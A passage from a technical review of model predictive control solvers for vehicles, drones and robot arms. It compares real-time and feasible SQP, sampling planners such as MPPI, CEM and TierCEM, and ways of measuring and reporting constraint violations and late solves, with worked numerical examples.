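With a = 0.5 and an optimum that moves 2 cm per step, the error settles at 2 cm or less. Suppose an obstacle then appears and the optimum moves 2 m at once. If 2 m is within the radius, the error is at most about 1 m after the next solve and below 10 cm after five solves. Five solves take half a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m. If 2 m is outside the radius, the inequality no longer applies, and the solver may converge to a different plan or fail to converge.

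An obstacle that appears suddenly can be worse than a large change in the optimum. If a pedestrian steps onto the planned path, the old plan passes through or near the centre of the new forbidden circle, and the scheme linearizes the constraint where its derivatives are misleading or zero. An obstacle that first appears at the far end of the horizon is much less dangerous, because the car still has four seconds to improve poor initial plans.

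Constraints that become active are a milder problem. If the cost is (u − a)² with u ≤ 1, and the parameter a changes from 0.9 to 1.1, the best u rises from 0.9 to 1. A method that extrapolates the previous solution along its derivative gives 1.1 and breaks the limit, whereas a quadratic problem that includes the constraint gives exactly 1. Verschueren and colleagues mention this as an advantage of RTI over methods that extrapolate from an interior-point solution. If the limit is curved, however, the quadratic problem contains only its linearization, so a constraint that becomes active after a large step can still be violated, as with the tyres.

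Liao-McPherson and colleagues also require the gradients of the active constraints to be linearly independent at the solution. This condition fails, for example, when the gap between the van and the road edge is exactly as wide as the car needs. The gradients of the two constraints then point in opposite directions, and if the gap narrows slightly, no solution exists. They further assume that the cost curves upward along the directions that the active constraints leave free, that disturbances are small and that the first guess is good.

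Under these conditions, the paper proves that enough iterations per control step keep the car within its constraints. According to the paper, the number of iterations derived from the proof is probably too conservative for certifying a controller. In a simulated lane change at 30 m/s in gusty wind, a single iteration per step gave nearly the same path as the fully solved problem in about a tenth of the computing time. With two iterations, the car kept a 7° limit on its heading exactly despite the gusts. The test had no obstacles. It supports the method's accuracy but gives little evidence about its speed, because even a single iteration took 0.067 s on average in MATLAB, more than the 0.04 s between control steps.

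Zanelli, Tran Dinh and Diehl (2019), in *Stability Analysis of Real-Time Methods for Equality Constrained NMPC*, prove the stronger result that one iteration per control step is enough if the steps are sufficiently short. The state changes less in a shorter step, so the solver has less to correct. But their proof covers only problems without inequality constraints, which excludes the rule about the van. It also assumes that each state has a unique solution, which they call somewhat restrictive and which is usually false when the road has room on both sides of a van.

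In *Suboptimal and Reduced-Order MPC via Timescale Separation*, Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026) extend the guarantees for short control steps to problems with limits on states and actions, and to planners whose simplified model leaves out fast processes, such as the current in a motor. They prove that with short enough control steps, a planner that runs only a finite number of iterations keeps recursive feasibility and brings the system to its target. They tested the method on a simulated two-link robot arm. At least one iteration has to fit into each control step, so a designer has to show that the longest step the proof allows gives the computer enough time to run one.

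These results also assume that the solver keeps tracking the same local optimum. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of how this can fail when an optimization algorithm controls a physical system directly. The algorithm follows the gradient of the cost (y² − 1)², which has equally good minima at −1 and 1. If the system responds instantly, the algorithm goes to 1. With a realistic delay in the response, the same starting point leads to 1, to −1 or to no stable state, depending on how aggressively the algorithm adjusts its output. The example isn't an MPC problem, but a similar failure could matter when a car can pass a van on either side, which is a reason to test the solver and the car together.

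### Stopping with a feasible plan

An ordinary SQP solver reduces the cost and the constraint violations at the same time, so stopping it early leaves both unfinished. Feasible SQP deals with the constraints first. Each outer iteration computes the derivatives once. The inner iterations keep these derivatives fixed, but after every step they recompute the constraint values and solve the quadratic problem again, until the solution stops changing.

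In the tyre example, with the derivatives fixed at their values at (1, 0), the first inner iteration gives (1, 0.3) as before. The actual constraint value there is 0.09, so the next iteration reduces x by 0.045. This gives (0.955, 0.3), which needs 100.1% of the grip. Another iteration gives (0.954, 0.3), which needs 100.005%. The inner loop converges to a point on the edge of the disc, because an iteration can leave the point unchanged only if the true constraint holds there.

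The resulting point satisfies the constraints, but its cost is about 8% above the optimum because the derivatives are out of date. The solver can stop here or run another outer iteration, which would recompute the derivatives and reduce the cost. The repeated steps are fast because they reuse the same derivatives, which take up a large part of the computing time.

Numerow and colleagues used this method to race 1:28-scale cars on a track 46 cm wide. The controller had to plan thirty times a second and ran one outer iteration each time. They compared it with RTI and with Ipopt, which solves the problem to a local optimum. In simulation, each method drove ten laps under random position disturbances of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 cm. On the physical track, only feasible SQP drove, and the other two methods later solved the recorded planning problems.

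| | Simulation | Physical cars |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems in which feasible SQP converged | 96.0–98.1% | 97.5–98.2% |
| Computing time relative to RTI | 1.27–1.54 times | 1.54–1.58 times |
| Computing time of Ipopt relative to feasible SQP | 3.3–3.9 times | 3.6–3.8 times |

Feasible SQP took 8 ms on average on the physical track. The ratios in the table imply roughly 5 ms for RTI and 29 ms for Ipopt. Each control step lasts about 33 ms, so Ipopt would be close to its deadline on average, and slower solves could miss it. The cars completed many consecutive laps at about 5.5 seconds each.

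Feasible SQP takes more computing time than RTI but produces feasible plans, while the paper reports clear constraint violations in RTI's plans. But the paper's measure of violation adds errors in the predicted motion to violations of the limits, so we can't tell from it how often RTI would have left the track. The paper also compares computing times only on problems where feasible SQP converged, which leaves out the cases most likely to be hard.

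The guarantee of feasibility at any time applies only after a complete outer iteration, which requires the inner loop to converge. The inner loop failed to converge in 2 to 4% of the problems, which at thirty plans a second means about one failure every second. The paper reports that falling back on the shifted previous plan worked well in these cases.

They also prove that the planning problem still has a solution after up to M solver failures in a row if the planner had a feasible plan before the failures, the car continues with that plan, and the disturbance in every step stays below some limit δ. The proof assumes that the car's motion responds smoothly to disturbances and that there is a prepared safe trajectory to which the car can always return in a fixed number of steps if it is close enough. The old plan, continued for M steps, must also end near that trajectory, which limits M.

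The tolerated disturbance shrinks quickly with M because errors accumulate while the car can't replan. The bound on δ is inversely proportional to 1 + L + L² + ... + L^(M−1), where L is the factor by which the car's motion can magnify an error in one step. If L is 1.2, this sum is 1 for a single failure, 7.4 for five and 26 for ten. With the rest of the bound held constant, a planner that has to survive ten failures in a row tolerates only a twenty-sixth of the disturbance it tolerates for one. The paper shows that a positive δ exists but doesn't calculate one for the cars.

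The prepared trajectory was a complete lap, computed before the race on an empty and fully known track. A car in traffic has no equivalent trajectory prepared in advance. The track boundary is also a soft constraint here, so when a disturbance makes it impossible to stay on the track, feasible SQP can return a plan that goes off the track but still counts as feasible. The only hard constraints are the torque and steering limits, the equations of motion, and the condition that the plan ends on the prepared lap.

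## Solving by sampling: MPPI and the cross-entropy method

A gradient-based solver improves one plan at a time, so it tends to stay on the same side of the van as its first guess. A sampling planner simulates hundreds or thousands of random plans and moves towards those with low cost. Two widely used methods of this kind are model predictive path integral control (MPPI) and the cross-entropy method (CEM). In their basic forms, both use only each plan's total cost and cannot handle a separate constraint such as g ≤ 0, so the designer has to build the 3 m rule into the cost or change the algorithm.

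### The two algorithms

MPPI goes through these steps each time the car replans:

1. Take the previous plan, shifted by one time step, as the nominal plan.
2. Add random noise to every action in it, and do this K times to get K different plans.
3. Simulate each plan with the model and add up its cost S. Each simulated run is a rollout.
4. Give each plan a weight that falls exponentially with its cost:

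```
w(j) = exp(−S(j)/λ) / [exp(−S(1)/λ) + ... + exp(−S(K)/λ)]
```

5. Average the plans with these weights, action by action. The result is the new nominal plan, and the car executes its first action.

The weights add up to 1. The designer chooses the temperature, λ. At a high temperature all plans get almost equal weight, and at a low temperature the plan with the lowest cost gets nearly all of it. The weights depend only on differences in cost, because adding 100 to every cost multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

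CEM starts with a bell curve for each number in the plan, with a mean and a variance. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw K plans from these bell curves.
2. Simulate them and rank them by cost.
3. Keep the best few, the elites.
4. Refit the bell curves to the elites:

```
new mean(t)     = average of u(t) over the elites
new variance(t) = average of (u(t) − new mean(t))² over the elites
```

The elites are usually closer together than the full sample, so the variance shrinks and the search narrows. After a fixed number of rounds, the planner returns the mean or the best elite. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,200 samples, 24 elites and 10 rounds in its main navigation test, or 12,000 rollouts per plan.

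### What speaks for sampling

Neither method needs derivatives, so the cost can include a fixed charge for a collision and the model can be a physics simulator in which a robot's feet hit the ground. The solver also no longer gets stuck on a plan through the centre of the van, because random plans veer to both sides and their costs differ. The rollouts are independent, so a graphics processor can run thousands of them at once.

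Sampling can be slower than SQP on an ordinary processor. In a simulated race car test, Didier and colleagues measured 8.6 ms on average for MPPI with only 40 samples and 1.1 ms for three SQP iterations.

Sampling can also escape from a local optimum, but only if the noise is large enough to reach a better plan. In the earlier example, the plan was stuck 2 m to the left of the van's centre, and the nearest safe position was 3 m to the right. Suppose the planner adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s to the car's sideways speed, independently at each of forty steps of 0.1 s. The noise mostly cancels, so the final position has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 m, and the 5 m move to safety is about eight standard deviations away. If each sample instead keeps the same random speed for the whole plan, the standard deviation is 4 m and many samples reach the other side. The correlation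 of the noise over time therefore matters, as well as the number of samples.

Sampling planners are weak on precision. Wang, Romeres and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Sampling MPC for Safe Contact-Rich Control*, simulated a robot arm on a mobile base that had to reach five target poses. Their sampling planner ended an average of 19 cm from the target, compared with 7.5 cm for a gradient-based planner. A planner that sampled first and switched to gradients near the goal was the fastest and most accurate, with an average error of 5.5 cm.

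Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026) prove in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* that MPPI with infinitely many samples takes a gradient step on a smoothed version of the planning problem, which makes it closer to gradient-based planning than it looks. The smoothing removes small local optima, but the best plan for the smoothed problem can be infeasible.

### Averaging two safe plans

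Suppose an obstacle extends 0.5 to either side of the centre line, and a single steering value u determines where the car passes it. One sampled plan has u = +1 and cost 10, the other has u = −1 and cost 10.5. Both are safe, but MPPI executes their average, which may not be, as with the two plans around the van:

| Temperature | Weight of +1 | Weight of −1 | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
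| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | +0.24 | collision |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | +0.46 | collision |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | +0.99 | clears |

A low temperature helps only when the costs differ enough. With costs of 10 and 10.01, the average at temperature 0.1 is +0.05, almost the middle of the obstacle. But a very low temperature makes the plan copy a single sample with all its noise.

Didier and colleagues explain the failure by showing which problem the average solves. Consider the plan u that is closest to all the samples in the weighted least-squares sense:

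```
minimize over u:    w(1) |u − u(1)|² + ... + w(K) |u − u(K)|²

set the derivative to zero:    2 w(1) (u − u(1)) + ... + 2 w(K) (u − u(K)) = 0

since the weights add up to 1:    u = w(1) u(1) + ... + w(K) u(K)
```

This is exactly the MPPI update. The constraints affect the weights through the costs, but the least-squares problem does not require its solution u to satisfy them.

The derivation also suggests a repair. In the example at temperature 1, the sum equals (u − 0.24)² plus a constant, and minimizing it over only the safe values gives u = 0.5, at the edge of the obstacle. Didier and colleagues do the equivalent for whole plans by adding the constraints to the least-squares problem and solving it with a few SQP iterations. These iterations leave the MPPI plan unchanged if it is already feasible. The constrained problem is nonconvex again, so the repair works only if the SQP solver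 finds a feasible plan.

Running MPPI for more iterations doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the road is symmetric, the steering lies between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation above 1. The curvature formula of Fazlyab and colleagues then implies that the smoothed problem has a single minimum. By symmetry, this minimum is at u = 0, which steers into the middle of the obstacle, so the planner would collide even if it converged perfectly.

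CEM also averages its elite samples. If 15 of 24 elites have u = +1 and 9 have u = −1, the new mean is +0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.97. About 38% of the next round's samples land in the obstacle. Later rounds can still settle on one side, but a planner that stops early and executes the mean hits the obstacle.

A planner can avoid this by executing one of the plans it has simulated. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues return the best elite. *Guaranteed-Safe MPPI Through Composite Control Barrier Functions for Efficient Sampling* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2024) centres the next round of samples on the average but sends the robot the first action of the lowest-cost rollout. *CSC-MPPI* (Park, Jang and Kim, 2025) first shifts the samples towards the feasible region with a gradient method. It then groups similar plans into clusters, chooses a representative of each cluster and executes the lowest-cost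 representative. In the example, +1 and −1 would fall into different clusters.

### When no sample is feasible

Choosing a single sample helps only if a safe one exists. Suppose a plan has to pass through a narrow gap, and a random sample has a chance of 0.5 of staying feasible at each step:

| Steps in the gap | Chance that one sample is feasible | Chance that all of 1,000 samples fail | Samples needed for a 95% chance of a feasible one |
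|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 38% | about 3,100 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 99.9% | about 3.1 million |

Doubling the length of the gap multiplies the number of samples needed by a thousand, more than a faster processor can make up for. The position of the nominal plan matters more. If the plan already runs through the middle of the gap, a sample's chance of staying in the gap may be 0.9 per step, and 12% of samples then pass through all twenty steps. Sampling is therefore least reliable just after a new obstacle has made the old plan useless, as is a single SQP iteration.

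CEM needs several feasible samples. With ten steps in the gap, 1,000 samples contain about one feasible plan on average. If they contain only one and the planner keeps 24 elites, at least 23 of the elites break the constraint and pull the mean towards themselves.

Increasing the noise is not a general solution either. Fazlyab and colleagues show that every exact MPPI step makes progress if the noise variance is at least a twelfth of the squared diameter of the feasible set. For a plan of eighty numbers, each between −1 and 1, that means a standard deviation of about 5.2. With that much noise, a random plan keeps all eighty numbers within their limits about once in 10^65 attempts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the guarantee assumes an exact average over all possible plans. For a finite sample, the paper adds two error terms but does not specify their size.

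When every sample breaks the constraint, a common way of writing the penalty stops working. Suppose the designer adds a fixed charge P to the cost of any plan that collides. If all K plans collide, then:

```
exp(−(S(j) + P)/λ) = exp(−P/λ) × exp(−S(j)/λ)
```

The factor exp(−P/λ) is the same for every plan, so it cancels out of the weights. Suppose one plan drives through the centre of the van with a task cost of 10, another clips its corner with a task cost of 12, and P is 1,000. At temperature 1, the plan through the centre gets 88% of the weight, as it would with no collision penalty or a larger one. In CEM, the penalty leaves the ranking unchanged, so the elites are still the plans with the lowest task cost.

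### Penalties, rejection and multipliers

A penalty that grows with the violation doesn't cancel out of the weights. At 100 per metre, a plan that breaks the 3 m rule by 3 m has a total cost of 310, and one that breaks it by 0.5 m has a total cost of 62, so the second gets practically all the weight. The designer has to match the penalty rate to the temperature. At this rate and a temperature of 1, a sample that violates the rule by 5 cm more than another, with other costs equal, gets less than 1% of the other's weight. One or two samples then determine the plan, and most of the 1,000 rollouts contribute almost nothing.

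The designer can also reject every infeasible sample by giving it a weight of zero. The constraint then stays hard, and the derivation by Fazlyab and colleagues covers this case exactly. But rejection works only if enough feasible samples remain. If none do, normalizing the weights divides zero by zero. Averaging feasible samples can also still produce a collision, as in the example with +1 and −1.

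Wang and colleagues compared rejecting samples that violate constraints with adjusting the penalty for violations during the search. In simulation, a four-legged robot trotted at 1 m/s past a round obstacle 1.5 m ahead, with a required margin of 0.3 m. Both methods avoided the obstacle. The share of usable samples quickly fell to almost zero with rejection but stayed at 100% with the adjusted penalty. The 100% figure is weak evidence for safety, because a method that never discards samples would keep even unsafe ones.

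Their method adds p × φ to the cost of each plan, where φ is the plan's worst violation and p is the current price. After each round, the price goes up:

```
p  ←  p + η × (weighted average of φ over the samples)
```

The designer sets the step size η. In the van example with p = 0, the plan through the centre (cost 10, violation 3 m) has 88% of the weight and the plan that clips the corner (cost 12, violation 0.5 m) has 12%. The weighted average violation is 2.7 m, so with η = 0.5, p rises to 1.35. In the next round, the plan that clips the corner gets 80% of the weight. A few such updates can replace a lot of manual tuning.

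This multiplier can't decrease, because φ is never negative. A true multiplier falls when its constraint becomes easy to satisfy, but this one stays high after a difficult moment and acts like a large fixed weight. Wang and colleagues give no formal guarantee of safety and name control barrier functions as a possible way to get one.

### Correcting every rollout

A control barrier function h is positive where the system is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The controller may choose only actions that keep h from falling too fast, for example by more than a tenth of its current value per step. With 10 m of room, the car may lose at most 1 m in the next step, and with 1 m of room at most 10 cm, so it slows down as it approaches the limit.

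Rabiee and Hoagg apply this rule inside every rollout. At each simulated step, a formula replaces the random action with the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition. Every sample then avoids the obstacles, so the planner doesn't need to search for feasible samples or penalize violations. If there are several constraints, the method combines them into one function with a smooth approximation of the minimum. With nine constraints and the paper's settings, the approximation is at most 0.11 below the true minimum, which makes the combined constraint slightly stricter than the originals.

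The method was tested on a simulated ground robot with speed limits, moving among six obstacles. With 1,000 samples of twenty steps, the robot reached four goals without violating a constraint. These runs illustrate the method, but they can't show how robust it is, because there were only four and the simulation used the planner's own model.

The guarantee assumes that the robot starts in the safe region, that its actions can influence h wherever h would otherwise fall below zero, and that the model is correct. The proof also treats time as continuous, although the rollouts use steps of 0.1 s. Most importantly, the formula sets no upper limit on the action. In the narrow street, the car at 20 m/s is 24 m from the van's centre and would have to brake at 9.5 m/s² to stop 3 m short of it. If the model has no braking limit, every rollout can stop in time, but the real car can't, because it can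 brake at only 8 m/s².

In *BR-MPPI*, Parwana, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that the method can lose its guarantee in this way when the actuators reach their limits. Their own method, BR-MPPI, loosens the barrier rule by giving each obstacle its own rate at which h may change. It samples these rates along with the actions, then adjusts both so that they agree. A sample can therefore approach one obstacle quickly and another slowly, and some samples pass on either side. In one simulated course with narrow gaps, ordinary MPPI needed 20,000 samples to find paths similar to the ones BR-MPPI found with 1,000.

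With this freedom, samples can enter obstacles again. An extra penalty near the boundary makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. Both barrier methods also require a model in which the actions enter linearly, and they use derivatives of h. They therefore lose some of sampling's advantages and don't apply directly to a neural network that predicts the next state from an image and an action.

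### Deciding which constraint to break

CEM can also handle constraints when it selects the elites. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues describe Wen and Topcu's constrained cross-entropy method, which selects the samples with the smallest violations when too few are feasible. Once enough samples are feasible, it selects by task performance. This works if the constraints and the task are compatible. If they conflict, the method has no rule for which constraint to give up, and standing still may satisfy all of them.

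Roldan Sanchez and colleagues propose TierCEM, which lets the designer rank the constraints. Each constraint has a margin that is positive when a plan satisfies it. Progress towards the goal can be one of the constraints. Suppose a round of samples contains four plans for a robot whose lane leads through a forbidden disk:

| Plan | Progress | Margin to the disk | Margin to the lane edge |
|---|---|---|---|
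| A, straight ahead | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| B, narrow detour | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| C, wide detour | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| D, standing still | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With the order progress, disk, lane, the first filter removes D and the second removes A. The lane filter would remove both remaining plans, so TierCEM keeps them and ranks B ahead of C by lane margin. If the lane ranks above the disk, only A is left after the lane filter. The disk filter would remove A, so TierCEM keeps it as the only elite and the robot crosses the disk. If progress comes last, only D survives the first two filters and the robot stays where it is.

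If some plans pass every filter, TierCEM ranks them by their margin on the last constraint. It then fits the next bell curves to the elites, as in ordinary CEM. The designer doesn't have to choose weights, and a gain on a lower-priority constraint can't compensate for violating a higher-priority one.

This strictness applies only to the sampled plans, so TierCEM relaxes a constraint when none of them satisfies it, even if a feasible plan exists that the search has not found. When a filter leaves a single plan, as in the second ordering, the refit reduces the variance to zero and the search can no longer explore, unless the program enforces a minimum variance.

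The navigation test has the same conflict between a lane and a disk. The robot moves at whatever velocity the planner chooses, so it can stop at any time. The table gives the number of runs out of 20, first with the disk ranked above the lane and then with the lane ranked above the disk. In TierCEM, progress ranked above both:

| Method | Reached the goal | Broke the higher-priority constraint | Broke the lower-priority constraint |
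|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | 20 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 20 and 20 |
| Feasibility-first CEM | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| One shared penalty weight | 20 and 20 | 20 and 11 | 12 and 20 |
| Separate weights, ratio 25 to 1 | 20 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 20 and 20 |

Feasibility-first CEM satisfied both constraints but never reached the goal. The planner with a shared weight behaved almost identically in both halves of the test because its weight does not encode the ranking. It crossed the disk in all 20 runs of each half and left the lane in 12 runs of the first and 11 of the second. With other shared weights from 0.05 to 2, it also crossed the disk in every run, and with a weight of 5 it reached the goal only twice.

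Separate weights did as well as TierCEM once the ratio was right, but at a ratio of 2.5 to 1 the planner broke the higher-priority lane constraint in 15 of 20 runs. TierCEM doesn't require the designer to search for this ratio, but its other settings matter. With the initial variance reduced from 1.00 to 0.75, TierCEM reached the goal in only 2 of 5 runs with the disk ranked higher and in none with the lane ranked higher. When the number of samples was also raised from 1,200 to 2,400, it reached the goal in no runs under either ranking.

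Changes to the course also caused failures. With two overlapping disks, TierCEM crossed the forbidden area in 2 of 10 runs although the disks ranked above the lane. With a narrower lane and the same ranking, it reached the goal in only 2 of 10 runs.

A robot with momentum is a harder case because it can't stop instantly. It started 1.6 units from the disk. At a speed of 1.4, its stopping distance was 0.82 and it avoided the disk. At a speed of 2, its stopping distance was 1.67 and it entered the disk. The ranking put avoiding the disk first, but at that speed no plan could.

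In the second test, a simulated task called Push-T, a round tool pushes a T-shaped block to a target. A disk again blocks the tool's lane. With an exact model, feasibility-first CEM did best at the original target distance. It violated each constraint less than 0.5% of the time and placed the block about as accurately as TierCEM. TierCEM with the disk ranked higher unnecessarily left the lane 65% of the time. Feasibility-first CEM fell behind only when the researchers moved the target further away, which raised its average final error from 21 to 88 pixels, compared with 31 for TierCEM.

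The researchers then replaced the exact model with DINO-WM, a learned world model that predicts future images as abstract features. Small neural networks estimated from these features how likely each constraint was to be violated and how far the block was from its target. Each row gives averages over 20 runs:

| Method | Final error (pixels) | Time inside the disk | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
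| TierCEM, disk ranked higher | 58 | 10.4% | 66.4% |
| TierCEM, lane ranked higher | 45 | 54.3% | 3.2% |
| Feasibility-first CEM | 105 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| One shared weight | 22 | 34.8% | 19.9% |
| Separate weights, disk 25 to 1 | 46 | 12.0% | 79.2% |
| Separate weights, lane 25 to 1 | 15 | 47.4% | 26.4% |

With a learned model, changing the order still changed which constraint TierCEM broke. But when the disk was ranked higher, the time TierCEM spent inside it rose from 0.5% with the exact model to 10.4%. This figure varied so much between runs that the difference from the 12.0% for separate weights means little. With the lane ranked higher, TierCEM kept to the lane much better than separate weights did, but it left the block three times as far from the target. This may be because the progress filter accepts any predicted reduction in distance, however small.

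The filters for the disk and the lane are also lenient. They accept a plan if the estimated probability of a violation is below 50% at every predicted step. A designer could set a lower threshold, but fewer samples would pass.

In another version of the task, a plan could succeed without violating the constraints. Reversing the ranking made almost no difference, and a single filter without priorities did about as well as TierCEM. Even so, the tool spent about 10% of the time inside the disk and 20% outside the permitted workspace. Ranking constraints helps when they conflict, but it can't correct the wrong predictions that lead to violations like these.

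In a separate navigation test with five runs per condition, the researchers introduced the two kinds of error one at a time. Random noise in the constraint margins made TierCEM so cautious that it never reached the goal. With exact margins but an 80% error in the model's robot speed, it reached the goal but broke constraints in three of the five runs.

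## Measuring how often plans and runs violate constraints

TierCEM broke constraints in three of five runs in one test and spent 10.4% of the time inside a forbidden disk in another. These two violation rates can't be converted into each other. Published rates range from under 1% to nearly 100%, partly because researchers count different things.

### What to count

Suppose the car makes 100 test drives of ten seconds each and replans every tenth of a second. The planner then solves 100 problems per drive and 10,000 in total. An engineer can count violations in four ways:

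- Failed solves are control steps at which the solver returns no acceptable plan in time.
- Predicted violations count once per faulty plan, however many of its steps break a constraint.
- Steps in violation are time steps at which the car itself is too close to the van.
- Runs in violation are drives in which this happens at least once.

If one car stops too close to the van for the last five seconds of its run, 50 of the 10,000 steps (0.5%) and one of the 100 runs (1%) violate the constraint. If fifty cars each enter the 3 m circle around the van for a single step, the share of steps is still 0.5%, but half the runs violate the constraint. For collisions, the share of runs matters more, because one step in violation is enough to wreck the car.

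Averaging compliance over time steps can hide serious failures. Hajieghrary and colleagues tested their driving controller on 150 recorded traffic scenes, each replayed in a simulator for about 19 seconds. One of the planners they compared it with, which generates 15 candidate plans and executes the one with the best score, left the road in 26% of the scenes. But its compliance with sixteen safety and traffic rules, averaged over time steps, was 91.5%, close to the 93.7% of the recorded human drivers.

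The compliance score also divides by all time steps, including those when a rule doesn't apply. If a stop sign matters in 20 of a scene's 187 steps and the car ignores it in 10 of them, the score is still 95%. A car violates the rule on avoiding other vehicles when it comes within about 0.6 m of one, so a violation need not be a collision. The human drivers broke this rule in 2% of steps and the controller in 1.5%. Part of this difference may arise because the replayed human drivers can't react to the simulated traffic.

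In *Safe Beyond the Horizon*, Yin, So and colleagues (2025) simulated a one-fifth-scale race car. They counted a collision when the car touched the track boundary and a crash when it went completely past it. With random disturbances, every planner they tested had a collision in almost every run, but their own planner had almost no crashes.

The period over which researchers count violations can have a similar effect. *DQ-MPCC* (Guevara, Recalde and colleagues, 2026) compares a conventional controller for flying a racing drone through eight gates with a new one that describes position and orientation together in coordinates fixed to the drone. In simulation, both controllers passed within the required 30 cm of the centre of every gate during the racing laps. When the researchers made the simulated gates solid, the conventional controller hit one in 17 of 100 runs and the new controller in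 2. All 17 collisions happened after the last lap, while the drone was slowing down, so the measurements from the racing laps had missed them.

### From a failure rate to a run

In the test by Hajieghrary and colleagues, 163 of 28,131 solves, or 0.58%, failed or missed the solver's tolerance. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one during ten seconds of driving would be high:

```
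chance of no failure in 100 solves     =  0.9942^100  ≈  0.56
chance of at least one failure         =  1 − 0.56    ≈  44%
```

By the same calculation, about 100 of the 150 scenes would contain a failure. The real number is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster. Consecutive problems are nearly identical, so an obstacle that makes the solver fail is usually still there a tenth of a second later. A failed solve also leaves a worse starting guess for the next one. Some scenes are also harder than others. Hajieghrary and colleagues found that the slowest solves were concentrated in the scenes where the car strayed furthest from the recorded path.

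The executed violations clustered in the same way. The controller did worst relative to the human drivers at staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit. In the half of the scenes where it strayed furthest from the recorded path, its compliance with these rules was on average 4.8 points lower than theirs. In the other half there was no difference.

The effect of a given failure rate depends on whether failures cluster. If 90% of failures are followed by another failure, they come in bursts of ten on average. At the same overall rate of 0.58%, the chance of any failure in ten seconds is then only about 6%, but an average burst leaves the car without a new plan for one second, in which it travels 20 m at 20 m/s. The shifted previous plan usually covers a single failure but is much less reliable over a long burst. A useful test report would therefore include the length of the longest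 burst as well as the overall rate.

### What zero violations can prove

If the chance of a violation is p in each run, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n it is close to 3/n:

| Runs, all without a violation | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
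| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A planner with no violations in 100 runs may still violate a constraint in 3% of future runs. This 3% limit assumes that the 100 runs are a random sample of the conditions the planner will face. A hundred runs on one track with different random noise give a limit for that track only.

A short test can miss violations. Guevara and colleagues tuned both controllers automatically and tested the fastest settings in five more simulated flights. The conventional controller's fastest setting completed all five, but in a larger test it exceeded the 30 cm margin in 10 of 93 completed flights, and they rejected it. At that rate, a controller would complete five flights without a violation more than half the time.

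### Late and failed solves

The failure rate of 0.58% comes from a test in which the solver had as much time as it needed. Hajieghrary and colleagues then repeated all 150 scenes with a time limit of 90 ms per solve, because their controller replans every 100 ms:

| | No time limit | 90 ms limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 28.4 ms | 28.5 ms |
| Mean time | 77.6 ms | 39.6 ms |
| 99th percentile | 1,080 ms | 96 ms |
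| Maximum | 5,740 ms | 104 ms |
| Solves that ended badly | 0.58% failed or missed the tolerance | 11.9% reached the limit |

Without the limit, 5% of solves took longer than 230 ms. The right-hand column is closer to real driving because a moving car can't wait for slow solves as a simulator can. In that column, the solver ran out of time about twenty times as often as it failed in the left-hand column. Even with the limit, the slowest solve missed the 100 ms deadline because Ipopt checks the elapsed time only between iterations.

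When a solve reaches the limit, Ipopt returns its best attempt so far, in which the gap between the predicted states and the model can be far larger than the tolerance. The researchers measured this gap in a separate run of 50 scenes, in which 1,102 of 9,374 solves reached the limit. They compared the first predicted state with the state that the model computes from the first action. In a third of these solves the two states matched exactly, and the median gap was below a millimetre, but 5% of the gaps exceeded 20 cm and the largest was 15.5 m. The controller removes the gap by simulating the first action with the model and using the result. This makes the executed step consistent with the model, but the rest of the plan may still be infeasible.

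On a subset of 40 scenes, a limit of 30 ms stopped 55% of the solves early. The controller followed the recorded route less closely, but its compliance with the safety and traffic rules was only 0.14 points below that of the human drivers. Frequent replanning may be one reason stopping early did so little harm in these tests.

Violations also increased in a case with no failed solves. The controller has four penalty weights, and the one for safety is normally the largest. When the researchers set all four to 10⁸, the solver never failed, but average compliance with the safety and traffic rules fell to about one point below the human drivers', compared with 0.04 points below with the normal weights. With equal weights, the planner could trade safety against less important rules.

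Even with the normal weights, compliance with the safety constraints settles just below 100%. Hajieghrary and colleagues used quadratic slacks because Ipopt solved the resulting problems more reliably. They attribute the shortfall to these slacks, but the slacks can't explain much of it. The weight on safety slacks is 10⁸, so crossing the road margin by 10 cm adds 10⁶ to the objective, which is more than exceeding the speed limit by 3 m/s at one step adds. Such a penalty should leave only tiny violations when a better plan is available nearby.

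Larger violations probably have other causes, such as a mismatch between the constraint and the rule it represents. The controller keeps the centres of two vehicles at least 3 m apart. Two 4.5 m cars, one behind the other, touch when their centres are 4.5 m apart, so they can overlap by 1.5 m without breaking the constraint. The paper lists this as a limitation. Counting predicted violations can't reveal this kind of error.

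A racing drone has less time per solve than a car. The controllers of Guevara and colleagues plan 100 times a second, so each solve has 10 ms, and the drone repeats its previous command if a solve is late. In simulation on the drone's own computer, the conventional controller finished 0.01% of its solves late and the new controller 0.45%. The new controller therefore had a late solve every 2.2 seconds on average, or more than one per lap.

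These simulations predicted solver failures in flight poorly. In simulation, the solver failed at only one control step across both controllers. In real flight, 5 of 11 attempts with the conventional controller and 1 of 7 with the new one failed, each after the controller reported a solver failure. The new controller was late more often but failed less often in flight, although with so few attempts the difference could be chance.

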